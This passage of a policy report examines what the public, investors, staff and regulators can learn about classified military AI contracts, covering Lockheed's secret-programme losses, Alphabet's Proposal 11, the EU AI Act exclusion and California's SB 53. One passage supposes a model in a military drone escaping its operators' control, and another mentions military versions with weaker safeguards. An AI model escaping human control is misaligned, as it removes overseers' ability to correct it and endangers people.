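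Large defence contractors have worked under these rules for decades. They include the money from secret programmes in their published accounts without saying what the programmes are.

Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21 bomber, calls its classified programmes "restricted". Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 gives the restricted share of each of its four divisions: about 40% in aircraft, under 5% in weapons and missile defence, 30% in sensors and electronics, and 45% in space. In the transcript of its *NOC Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, managers put the figure for the whole company at over 30%. Investors can see that Northrop depends heavily on secret work, and in which divisions, without learning what any programme does.

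Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, gives no such percentages in the business description of its *Form 10-K* for 2025. It tells investors that part of its business is classified and "cannot be specifically described", and that the results of this work are included in its accounts. It also says it cannot insure government property against loss on some classified contracts, because it can't tell a commercial insurer what it would be insuring. Elsewhere in the report, it warns that secrecy limits what it can say about risks, disputes and claims.

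Lockheed Martin reports separately on a secret programme when it goes badly wrong. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 28 June 2026, has several paragraphs on an unnamed programme in the company's aircraft division. Lockheed discloses that the first phase has a fixed-price contract with a bonus for controlling costs, that the software performed poorly, and that the company made safety-critical changes after "a discrete event". It doesn't disclose what the aircraft is, which agency ordered it or what the event was.

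Aggregate disclosure would be harder for an AI developer. Northrop has enough restricted programmes that an overall percentage doesn't expose any one of them. If a developer had only one secret contract, publishing the total would reveal that contract's value. Reporting in broad ranges, as companies do with secret surveillance orders, would help. A developer's secret revenue might also be immaterial, in which case securities law would give it no reason to publish a total.

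### Lockheed's secret losses

Between October 2024 and July 2025, Lockheed announced three sets of losses involving classified programmes, and each time its share price fell sharply. The share prices come from the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), which began an investor lawsuit against the company.

| Announcement | Losses before tax | Share price that day |
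|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | $80 million on a classified aircraft programme, and a further loss in the helicopter and naval systems division | Fell 6.1% to $576.98 |
| 28 January 2025 | $1.7 billion, all on classified programmes | Fell 9.2% to $457.45 |
| 22 July 2025 | $1.6 billion, of which $950 million was on a classified aircraft programme | Fell 10.8% to $410.74 |

The January figure covered the last quarter of 2024 (Lockheed Martin, 2026). About $1.3 billion of it came from a classified contract in the missiles division. Lockheed had bid against competitors for that contract and agreed to fixed prices for later phases, and it now expected to lose money on each of those phases. Its losses on classified work for all of 2024 came to $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025).

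Only $950 million, or 59%, of the $1.6 billion in losses that Lockheed reported in July came from classified programmes. Another $570 million came from a helicopter programme for Canada and $95 million from one for Turkey, and Lockheed discusses both by name in its filings. Many accounts get this wrong, which makes secrecy look responsible for losses that had nothing to do with it. Kahn Swick & Foti's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025), a notice from a law firm looking for clients, describes the whole $1.6 billion as losses on classified programmes, and so does the complaint itself.

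Bloomberg Law's *Lockheed Investor Sues After Classified Program Profit Hit* (2025) reported that the July fall in Lockheed's share price was the steepest in a day since October 2021. With about 232 million shares outstanding, the company lost roughly $11.6 billion in value, seven times the losses it announced. Lockheed also cut its profit forecast that day, so the secret programme can't explain all of the fall. But Lockheed had told investors of large losses on the same programme six months earlier, and they had no independent way to judge whether more would follow.

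A shareholder, Muhammad Khan, sued in New York on 28 July 2025 on behalf of everyone who had bought Lockheed's shares since January 2024. He alleged that the company lacked effective controls over its cost estimates and overstated its ability to deliver on time and on budget, and that this made its optimistic statements misleading. He did not argue that Lockheed should have revealed what the programmes were. Two Teamsters union pension funds now lead the case, according to *Khan v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025), a web page by their lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow.

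The complaint quotes Lockheed's annual report for 2023, in which the company said that the business risks of classified contracts had historically not differed materially from those of its other government work. Lockheed repeated that sentence in its report for 2025 but added that certain classified fixed-price contracts "carry higher performance risk". That warning contains nothing secret, so Lockheed could have given it earlier if it had known of the risk earlier. Whether it did know is much of what the court has to decide.

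The investors amended their complaint in January 2026. Other shareholders have brought two related suits in Maryland on the company's behalf against its directors and managers. One accuses the chief executive, Jim Taiclet, of selling $12.8 million of shares on inside information. All three cases were pending when Lockheed reported in July 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations since. Lockheed told investors that it did not expect the cases to have a material effect on its finances. By then its total losses had reached about $1.8 billion on the secret aircraft programme and $1.5 billion on the missile programme. Neither figure had grown in the first half of 2026.

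Secrecy could make such a case hard to try. Abrams, who handles claims for an insurer of company directors, notes that investors may struggle to prove their case when the evidence involves national security. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In 2011, in a dispute over the cancelled A-12 stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left the Pentagon and its contractors where they were before the lawsuit, because secrecy prevented a fair hearing of the contractors' main defence. Lockheed settled an earlier shareholder suit over government contracts for $19.5 million in 2013. Abrams estimates that this was about a tenth of the most the investors could have won.

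Judging by Lockheed's filings, an AI developer could probably disclose the finances of secret work, but not much else. Lockheed published the size of its losses, the kind of contract and some of the technical causes, apparently without exposing the programmes, though its shareholders still know nothing about what the aircraft is for.

### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can make four arguments: disclosure shows an enemy what the military can do, an enemy can piece harmless facts together, suppliers and their staff become targets, and companies will refuse defence work if they have to talk about it. If any of these arguments holds for a fact about a contract, it is a reason not to publish that fact. The table gives a rough rating of how much each argument counts against publishing each fact about a general-purpose AI model.

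| Fact | Shows capabilities | Can be pieced together | Creates targets | Deters companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Weak | Weak | Weak for well-known developers | Moderate |
| Customer | Weak for a whole department, strong for a covert unit | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Value | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Purpose | Strong if specific | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Limits on use | Weak for legal limits, strong for technical filters | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
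| Actual use | Strong, until the operation is over | Strong | Strong | Strong |

#### Disclosure reveals capabilities

Disclosing the precise purpose of a contract can reveal a great deal. If the Pentagon disclosed that it had bought a model to translate one rare dialect, the dialect's speakers would know they were being monitored. A record of how the model was used could reveal even more. But most of this information loses its value with time, which supports delaying disclosure as much as withholding the information altogether.

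The first three facts usually reveal little, since the Pentagon itself has named many of its suppliers and a price does not show what a model can do.

AI adds a complication because anyone can buy access to a commercial model and test what confuses it, whereas no foreign army can buy a B-21 to look for its weak points. If a contract names the exact version in military use, an enemy knows which model to practise on. That is a good reason to keep version numbers and the details of safety filters out of a public register, but not to hide the developer's name, since a capable enemy would test all the leading models anyway.

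Disclosing legal limits is different from disclosing technical ones. An enemy would learn nothing useful from a published ban on domestic surveillance. It might learn a little about what it will face from a published ban on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's own directive on such weapons is already public.

#### Harmless facts can be pieced together

A contract's date, its value and the office that signed it may each be harmless, but combined with job adverts and staff travel, they could show that one command had suddenly started preparing for something. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic problem. The classification order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals a connection that the separate facts do not.

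The Supreme Court accepted it too, in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had asked for the names of the researchers and institutions that carried out MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the names, partly because a small detail may help a foreign intelligence service that already has other pieces of information. The case is probably the best precedent for a developer or agency that wants to hide even the existence of an intelligence contract.

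The mosaic argument can also protect abuses such as those in MKULTRA, where some researchers gave LSD to people who had not agreed to take it. And it could justify withholding almost anything, because almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. An official who relies on it should be able to name the other facts and say what they would reveal together. Officials could probably do that for a live feed of the office, date and purpose of every order, but rarely for a yearly list of contracts above some minimum value.

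#### Suppliers and staff become targets

Foreign intelligence services try to hack military suppliers and recruit their employees. A public entry naming an intelligence agency as a customer could make a small, little-known company a target. The same entry would add almost no risk for OpenAI or Google, which every foreign service already has reason to watch.

Staff face a more personal risk, particularly the engineers whom OpenAI's contract allows it to send to military commands. But disclosing the six facts would not require giving anyone's name, workplace or travel dates. The danger comes mostly from the sixth fact, because a report that a model had helped choose targets for a particular strike might expose the people who worked on it to revenge.

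Companies sometimes stretch this premise to cover protests, boycotts and bad publicity. These don't damage national security, though they can be unpleasant and expensive, and an official who classified a contract to spare a supplier from them would be misusing the power to classify.

#### Companies may refuse defence work

This premise is stronger for AI developers than for traditional contractors. Lockheed got 63% of its 2025 sales from the Pentagon, so it could hardly give up that work. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement came to about 0.15% of its revenue a year after signing, so a developer in its position could drop the work as soon as losing customers or staff outweighed the income. The military might then have to use worse models.

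Google's withdrawal from Project Maven gives the argument some support. But Google has since returned to military work, and the Pentagon has publicly named it and seven other companies as suppliers to its classified networks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some of their terms, and neither did so in order to withdraw. A company would also have less to fear from a rule that covered all its competitors, because none of them could win cautious customers by keeping such work secret.

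Disclosing a contract's value probably wouldn't drive companies away. Its purpose and actual use are more likely to upset people, and the limits on use could go either way, since strict limits might reassure staff while loose ones might alarm them. But if a developer would stop the work once its employees and customers knew about it, secrecy is protecting the developer from their judgement rather than keeping information from an enemy. A government may still think this justified to get the best technology in wartime, but it should defend the choice openly as a concession to reluctant suppliers.

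#### How far to trust a classification

The usual reply to all four premises is that governments classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information did not need to be classified. Erwin Griswold, who had argued for the government in 1971 that publishing the Pentagon Papers would harm national security, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat from their publication. Haave's figure was a guess, and Griswold was writing about one set of documents. But officials also have a reason to overclassify, because releasing a real secret may end their careers and they seldom suffer for classifying a harmless document.

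This weakens the case for accepting a classification without question, as Rules 171 and 0-6 allow a company to do, but it doesn't show that any particular contract is harmless to disclose. Even if half of all secrets are unnecessary, a developer's employees can't tell from outside whether a given contract needs to be secret. Someone with a security clearance and no stake in the contract would have to judge that.

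Over-classification is easiest to suspect when officials hide a fact in one case but publish the same sort of fact in another. For example, the Pentagon allowed OpenAI to publish its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but blacked out the contract's section on oversight. Technical detail about the filters might justify the redaction, but a summary of who can stop a particular use, and on what grounds, would probably not help an enemy.

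## What shareholders, users, staff and affected people can claim to know

Even when publishing a fact about a military contract would do no harm, the developer owes it only to people who have a claim to it. Shareholders say they have a claim because they own the company, users because they pay for its products, and staff because they build them. People in other countries may have none of these ties to a developer, but its models could help an army watch or attack them.

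### Shareholders and Alphabet's Proposal 11

On 5 June 2026 shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, voted on Proposal 11, a request for the board to publish a report on the risks from gaps in the company's control over data that passes through Google's services and cloud. The report would have covered how those gaps could lead Google's products to "facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments that overreach. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the proposal's full text.

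The sponsor, the investment firm Zevin Asset Management, set out its argument in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026). Google sells to armies and border agencies, whose mistakes or abuses can do severe harm. That harm can cost Alphabet money through fines, lawsuits, lost staff or attacks on its property. Shareholders can't tell from what Alphabet publishes whether its safeguards would prevent this, because it doesn't disclose which contracts go to the board for review or what would make it step in.

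Some of the risks are fairly concrete. In 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard named Alphabet's Middle Eastern sites as possible targets. The proposal also objected to "alert mechanisms" in Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. *The Guardian* had reported in October 2025 that Israel required Google and Amazon to signal secretly when a foreign court ordered them to hand over Israel's data. A company that did so might break the law of the country whose court gave the order, and its investors would have had no way to anticipate this.

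More than 40 investors, who managed $1.15 trillion across all their investments, backed the proposal. Their Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.05% of the company's $4.4 trillion value, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, was a more important supporter. NBIM, which manages the fund, explained the vote with standard wording for cases where a company's disclosure "does not meet our needs as a financial investor". The fund voted against proposals on board oversight of AI and on the data used to train models, so it did not support every proposal about AI.

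Alphabet's board called the report "duplicative", citing the company's yearly report on responsible AI and its Transparency Report, which has counted governments' requests for users' data since 2010. But those counts don't show what governments do with tools they have bought from Google. The board also said that Google Cloud may not use customers' data for its own purposes, which is reassuring about Google's conduct but not about its customers'. The board did not mention Nimbus in its reply. On the question that mattered most to the sponsors, the report would not have duplicated anything the board cited.

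The proposal received about 6% of the vote, but that figure understates its support among ordinary shareholders, because Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each. According to the proxy statement, Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, together about 7.48 billion. A financial data company reported in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) that shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on Proposal 11, with 744 million in favour. If both founders followed the board's advice and voted against, about 15% of the other 4.89 billion votes were in favour. The data company excluded all the ten-vote shares, including those held by other people, and calculated 18.5% support. Both figures are estimates, because Alphabet doesn't publish results by type of share.

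The sponsors' own shares can account for less than 1% of the votes in favour, so nearly all the support came from other investors. Still, more than four-fifths of outside shareholders did not support the proposal, which is the best argument against saying that owners want it. They weren't just deferring to the board, because the data company estimated by the same method that 96% of outside votes supported one vote per share and that most opposed the executives' pay, both against the board's wishes.

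But Proposal 11 was a poor test of whether shareholders want to know about military contracts. The ballot described it as a report on data privacy. The proposal allowed Alphabet to omit proprietary information, and Zevin stressed that it was not a request for an assessment of Nimbus in particular. Alphabet could have complied without disclosing any of the six facts about any contract.

Other opponents thought the proposal was aimed at Israel. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, and its affiliate JLens, an investment adviser, urged shareholders to reject it for this reason. Nimbus is the only government contract the proposal names. But the report it requested would have covered every government, and Zevin's filing also discusses US immigration enforcement, the Pentagon and Saudi Arabia.

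### Votes at other companies

Similar proposals have won more support elsewhere. In December 2025, 26.3% of votes at Microsoft supported a report on whether the company's human rights checks catch customers who misuse its AI and cloud services, according to Microsoft. Another proposal, for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, received 27.5%. No founder controls Microsoft, so these figures need no adjustment for a controlling founder's votes.

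Combs (2025), in *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal*, reported that the lead sponsor of the first proposal was a Catholic women's organisation, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary. The sponsor had an advantage over Zevin because shareholders already knew that Microsoft's earlier checks had missed something. Ten weeks earlier, the company had said that its own review supported parts of the *Guardian* report on Israeli surveillance. More than 70% of the votes went against the proposal. ADL (2025) welcomed the defeat but warned that support for such campaigns was growing.

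Microsoft's shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. The sponsors hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

In 2022, about 40% of votes at Amazon supported a shareholder proposal for a study of its checks on customers who buy surveillance and cloud technology, a larger share than similar proposals later received at Microsoft and Alphabet. Investors have since become less willing to support social and environmental proposals of any kind, so the lower figures don't show that they care less about this subject in particular.

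The strongest result was at Palantir, where 56% of investors who were not insiders voted for a human rights assessment, according to a nun whose congregation sponsored a proposal there. That figure comes from a campaigner, but NBIM also voted for the assessment, and it would make sense for investors to want more information from a company that earns over half its revenue from governments.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to ask for disclosure through proposals. In 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals to a vote. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, has been asking companies to keep accepting proposals even if the rule is rescinded (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft agreed to do so through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder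 proposal rights through 2027*). Alphabet's Proposal 11 won more than the 5% it needed to return to the ballot next year, but without the rule its sponsors might have to rely on the company to accept it voluntarily.

Shareholders' claim to know is strongest for facts that bear on risk: who the sensitive customers are, what limits the contracts contain and whether the company can enforce them. Their claim to know what a particular contract is for is weaker. An investor who objects to military work on principle has a real interest in knowing about it, but that interest mostly falls outside the legal test of materiality, and the votes suggest that most other investors don't share it.

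### What users did after OpenAI's Pentagon deal

*What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, an essay by the London campaign group Privacy International, argues that investors, customers and "people everywhere" deserve to know how companies sell and deploy their systems, partly because users' money and data help to build them. Someone who doesn't want to support military work can avoid doing so only if they know which companies do it.

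Some users clearly care about military work. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its classified deal with the Pentagon, US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day, according to estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm. The typical daily change is about 9%. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13%, while downloads of Claude rose 51% and took it to the top of Apple's US chart.

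These figures are less dramatic than they look because they measure a one-day change from an unknown starting number, and people who delete an app can keep their account or reinstall it later. Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon also gave Claude a great deal of publicity, so some new users may just have been curious. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants within days, but that included people who had only signed up or shared a message. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.2% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

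Users could object within a day because OpenAI voluntarily announced the deal, while Google's classified agreement came out through the press two months later. A company that watched OpenAI lose users that weekend might well decide to announce less.

### Does a customer have a right to know about other customers?

Users usually have no claim to know who a developer's other customers are. People buy paper or electricity without learning who else the supplier serves, and most would not want the supplier to name them as customers. If users were entitled to a developer's whole customer list, they could find out which law firms and abortion clinics used its models.

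Government agencies have a much weaker claim to this privacy. They spend public money, and they can use a model to watch or arrest the people who helped pay for it. That is a reasonable case for telling users about government customers, but it rests more on the state's power than on any right that comes with a subscription.

Consumer protection law restricts what a company can tell users about its military work, but doesn't require the company to describe that work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

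The consumer test could cover contracts too small to matter under securities law if knowing about them would have led users to choose a different product.

Silence alone is rarely deceptive, but it can be unfair. In 1984, the FTC held that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn adequately that its tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver. A claim of unfairness needs a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and a user who is upset to learn about a developer's military work probably hasn't suffered one.

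A usage policy could be deceptive if it gave users a false impression. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What the developer tells users | What it does | Is it likely to be deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about military customers | Supplies an army | No |
| It develops AI responsibly | Supplies a system for choosing targets | No, because the claim is too vague |
| Nobody may use its models for weapons | Secretly exempts an army | Probably, if the ban would influence users' choices |
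| Nobody may use its models for weapons, but governments may get exceptions | Exempts an army | Probably not |
| It will not use customers' conversations to build military systems | Does so | Yes |

Anthropic's policy resembles the fourth example, because the company has told the public since 2024 that it may adjust its restrictions for some government customers. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it accepted looser terms after saying that its usage policies would apply to the Pentagon. A statement that was true in 2025 did not become deceptive when the terms changed, but it could have if OpenAI had kept repeating it to users afterward.

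A developer's promise about weapons is similar to Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, because it is addressed to people who may care how a company behaves as well as what it sells. When an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over those statements, Nike made an argument similar to one a developer might make, that its choice of customers has nothing to do with the product. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that the state's consumer laws could apply to the statements because Nike had made them to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the main question, and Nike settled.

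EU law goes somewhat further. It bans companies from misleadingly omitting information that an average consumer needs to make an informed choice. It also treats a company as misleading consumers if the company breaks a firm, checkable commitment in a code of conduct it has told them it follows. A court might not accept one company's usage policy as such a code, but if it did, developers would have a stronger reason to keep their policies accurate.

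Enforcement is the main weakness of consumer law here. Users can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC is part of the same federal government that wants some of these contracts kept quiet. State attorneys general are more independent, and many state laws let consumers sue. But nobody can bring a case until someone discovers the exemption, so consumer law works best after a leak.

### What staff want to know about their own work

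Employees have a more personal argument for disclosure because they share some responsibility for the foreseeable effects of their work. They can't judge whether to continue with it if they don't know what it is for. They also can't withdraw work they have already done, whereas users can stop using a product.

Staff protests over military work increased in 2025 and 2026. During the February dispute, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to keep to the two limits Anthropic had defended. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon deal. She said surveillance of Americans without court oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

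In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. They warned that military uses of the company's AI could "cause irreparable damage to Google's reputation", according to Zevin Asset Management. Google went ahead with the work, and UK staff at its AI laboratory, DeepMind, then voted to unionise, ImpactAlpha reported.

Microsoft employees protesting Israel's use of Azure interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025. In August, protesters camped on its campus near Seattle and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of the employees involved. In 2024, Google had fired employees who protested against Nimbus, according to Nolan. Employees who publicly ask what a contract is for therefore risk losing their jobs.

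The employees in these protests were arguing about terms they had not read, which made it easy for managers to dismiss their objections as uninformed. The protests don't prove that staff were right about the contracts, or show what most staff think. Google's parent employs about 190,000 people, and fewer than one in 200 signed the April letter, though fear of dismissal may have kept some staff from signing.

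Most staff don't work on military projects, which is the hardest problem for their claim to know. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reading images improves it for both hospitals and armies. She can't separate the two uses, so knowing the purpose of every contract would not help her choose her tasks. She could only decide whether to work for Google at all, and for that she needs to know roughly who the military customers are and what limits they have accepted.

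An engineer assigned to adapt a model for a military command has a much stronger claim to know. He should learn the purpose of the work before he accepts the assignment, even if he first needs a security clearance and can't repeat what he hears. The company can tell him without telling its whole workforce.

Employers can answer that nobody has to work for them, and that managers and boards decide which customers to serve. That is a good argument against giving staff a veto, but a less persuasive one for keeping them ignorant, since they can't decide to leave over a contract they have never heard of. Some staff also joined relying on a promise. Those who joined Google between 2018 and early 2025, for example, did so while it publicly refused to build AI for weapons.

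US law gives these employees no general right to know who their employer's customers are. California forbids employers to knowingly misdescribe a job to persuade someone to move for it, but a recruiter who never mentions the armed forces has probably not broken that law.

Investors have noticed that unhappy staff can harm a company. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim investment firm that supported Proposal 11, told Nolan that many students had pledged not to work for Alphabet, and he worried about its ability to recruit. The pledges also give some support to the argument that disclosure would drive companies away from defence work.

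### People affected abroad

An army may use a developer's models to watch or attack people who have no shareholder vote and have never used the developer's products.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give the best-known account of what a company owes the people it affects. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights wherever they operate, and people who suffer harm should have access to a remedy. The principles don't legally bind companies, though many developers have said they follow them.

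They ask a company to carry out due diligence, in these steps:

1. Find out how its own activities, or those of customers it supplies, could harm people, and consult those people where possible.
2. Act on what it finds. If a customer is causing the harm, the company should use whatever influence it has, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.
3. Check whether its response worked.
4. Tell outsiders how it is dealing with the risks, especially when affected people or their representatives raise concerns.

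Under the principles, a company should report formally where the harm could be severe, with enough information for readers to judge whether its response was adequate. The principles exempt legitimate commercial secrets and information that would put affected people or staff at risk. They don't require a company to publish its contracts. But a company that sells surveillance tools to an army and publishes nothing on how it prevents abuse clearly falls short of them.

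Companies have to take more care in wars and occupations. A cloud provider can't use the same procedure for an army at war that it ordinarily uses for a retailer. IPJC (2026), a proposal that Microsoft's shareholders will soon consider, relies on this point to argue that the company should examine how well its checks work.

Governments have turned only part of this into law. The EU's directive on corporate due diligence covers suppliers and some distributors but mostly leaves out what customers do with a product, which is where the worst harm from AI is likely to happen.

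Developers' own promises also leave out most of these people, because the limits OpenAI and Anthropic set on surveillance protect only Americans. Irion, who teaches information law in Amsterdam, explains that this follows a division in US law. The Constitution protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 allow agencies to intercept foreigners' communications abroad. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" therefore permits extensive surveillance of foreigners abroad.

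Privacy International thinks this is indefensible for companies with users all over the world. It argues that people would find a privacy policy absurd if it openly declined to protect non-American customers. Alphabet earned just over half of its 2025 revenue outside the United States. A French subscriber who reads that a developer has banned "domestic" mass surveillance may not notice that the ban doesn't cover people in France.

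The obvious objection to giving every affected person a right to know is that intelligence agencies exist to spy on foreigners. No government warns the people it is watching, some of whom are planning attacks. Such a right would even entitle an enemy general to learn which model an agency was using to read his messages.

This is a very good reason not to tell individuals that they are under surveillance or publish how an agency is using a model against them, but it doesn't justify hiding whether a developer's limits protect foreigners at all. An enemy general gains almost nothing from reading that a company forbids the indiscriminate collection of a population's calls, because the ban would not protect him from being targeted individually.

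Disclosure would still help people abroad less than the other groups. Shareholders can sell, users can switch and staff can resign, but a family in Gaza can't opt out of a database. The people whose calls the Israeli military stored on Azure depended on journalists to reveal this and on Microsoft to act. Irion therefore prefers binding international rules on surveillance to better promises from companies. Until such rules exist, affected people mostly need someone who can see the contracts and has the power to change them.

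## What regulators and legislators are told

Regulators and legislators can read military AI contracts in confidence, so they are the obvious people to do it on behalf of those who can't. But the main AI laws exclude much military work, and US agencies withhold much of what they know about their own AI.

Overseers also need some facts that would be of little use to the public. Suppose a regulator tests the version of a model that hospitals buy and finds that it refuses to help with a cyberattack. That result is little evidence of how a version adapted by the developer for the Pentagon would behave, and the Pentagon has asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse. Anyone who stole the Pentagon version would have a powerful model with weaker safeguards, so even a regulator concerned only with civilian safety has reason to ask whether such a version exists and how it differs.

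Investigating an incident takes more information. To find out whether Claude contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, an investigator would need to know which version the military was using, what staff asked it and what they did with the answers. Only the Pentagon is likely to have those records. Checking whether a customer keeps to a contract's limits requires both the terms and the records of use. An overseer who could question only OpenAI might read its entire ban on "deliberate" surveillance without learning whether anyone had broken it.

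### The EU's military exclusion

Under *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. The exclusion therefore covers private developers as well as armies.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act explains the exclusion of military and national security systems by noting that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs military action. But the laws of war, which bind those who fight, don't require a software company to tell a regulator what it has sold.

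The Act applies to a system that a developer supplies for both military and civilian purposes, though the army's own use of it remains excluded. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties, which continue even when a customer runs the model on a classified network, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance software. The developer must keep technical documents for the EU's AI Office that cover the model's intended tasks, usage policy and distribution methods. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

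Mistral has an agreement with the French armed forces. The EU AI Act requires it to document the general model it sells to businesses, and the AI Office can ask for those documents, but Mistral does not have to list its military customers. The Act would not cover a separate system built only for the French army. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a *model* built only for an army, because the exclusion mentions only systems.

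Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, warns in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published by Tech Policy Press, that civilian and military AI are increasingly hard to separate. Some European companies sell to both armies and police forces. A system built for soldiers falls under the AI Act once a police force starts using it, but the regulator may not know that the police have it.

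Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* identifies the related difficulty of separating national security from public security. Police work belongs to public security, and the Act covers it. A government that wanted to avoid the Act's surveillance rules would therefore have a reason to call a police operation national security.

Data protection law may cover some of the work the AI Act leaves out. As Verfassungsblog explains, the EU's highest court has limited that law's national security exemption to purely governmental activity. A company that handles personal data for an intelligence agency may still have to answer to a data protection regulator. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's regulator to investigate Microsoft's storage of data for the Israeli military, which the AI Act would do little to address.

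### California and New York

American states have gone further than the federal government in regulating the largest developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified version. The report must state the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on them.

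Under SB 53, making a model available to almost any outside party counts as deploying it, with no exception for armed forces. A developer that gave the Pentagon a substantially modified model would therefore seem required to publish a report. The developer might argue that a prototype agreement is mainly for developing the model, a purpose the law exempts.

Even if the duty applied, the report might contain very little. A restriction relaxed for one customer would not be "generally applicable", so the report could list the civilian limits and omit the Pentagon's exemption from them. The developer may also redact whatever it must to protect national security. It has to describe and justify the redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to any official.

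SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The Pentagon could probably override a state reporting requirement by putting a secrecy clause in the contract. As worded, though, the exception applies only to direct contracts, so it would not cover a developer that sold its model through Palantir.

The rules on incidents are narrower still. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which the model takes one of a few listed actions. These include helping to make a chemical or nuclear weapon, and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it. The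 definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government".

The death toll in the Minab strike was far above the 50-death threshold, but Anthropic would probably not have had to report the strike even if Claude played a part. If the strike was lawful, the federal exclusion applies. If it was unlawful, Anthropic would have had to report it only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and Amodei says that a human makes the final decision. The exclusion mentions only the US federal government, so it does not cover a foreign army's use of an American model.

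But the exclusion has a possibly accidental gap. A developer must also report any loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and this requirement doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. If a model in a military drone escaped its operators' control and injured one soldier, the developer would apparently have to tell a state emergency office, unless federal secrecy rules or the contract prevented it.

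The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the federal exclusion, and allows the same redactions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Large developers must also file a statement every two years that names their main owners and contacts. The office decides what else the statement must contain, so it could try asking whether a developer makes a separate version for government, though a developer might well challenge the question in court.

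Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. This confidentiality is sensible for a report describing a security flaw. It also means that if either state did receive a report about military AI, probably only a few officials would read it, and they would usually lack the clearances to ask the Pentagon about it.

### The federal testing framework

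At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order asks developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress. OpenAI published its own plan for federal oversight the day after Trump signed the order (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

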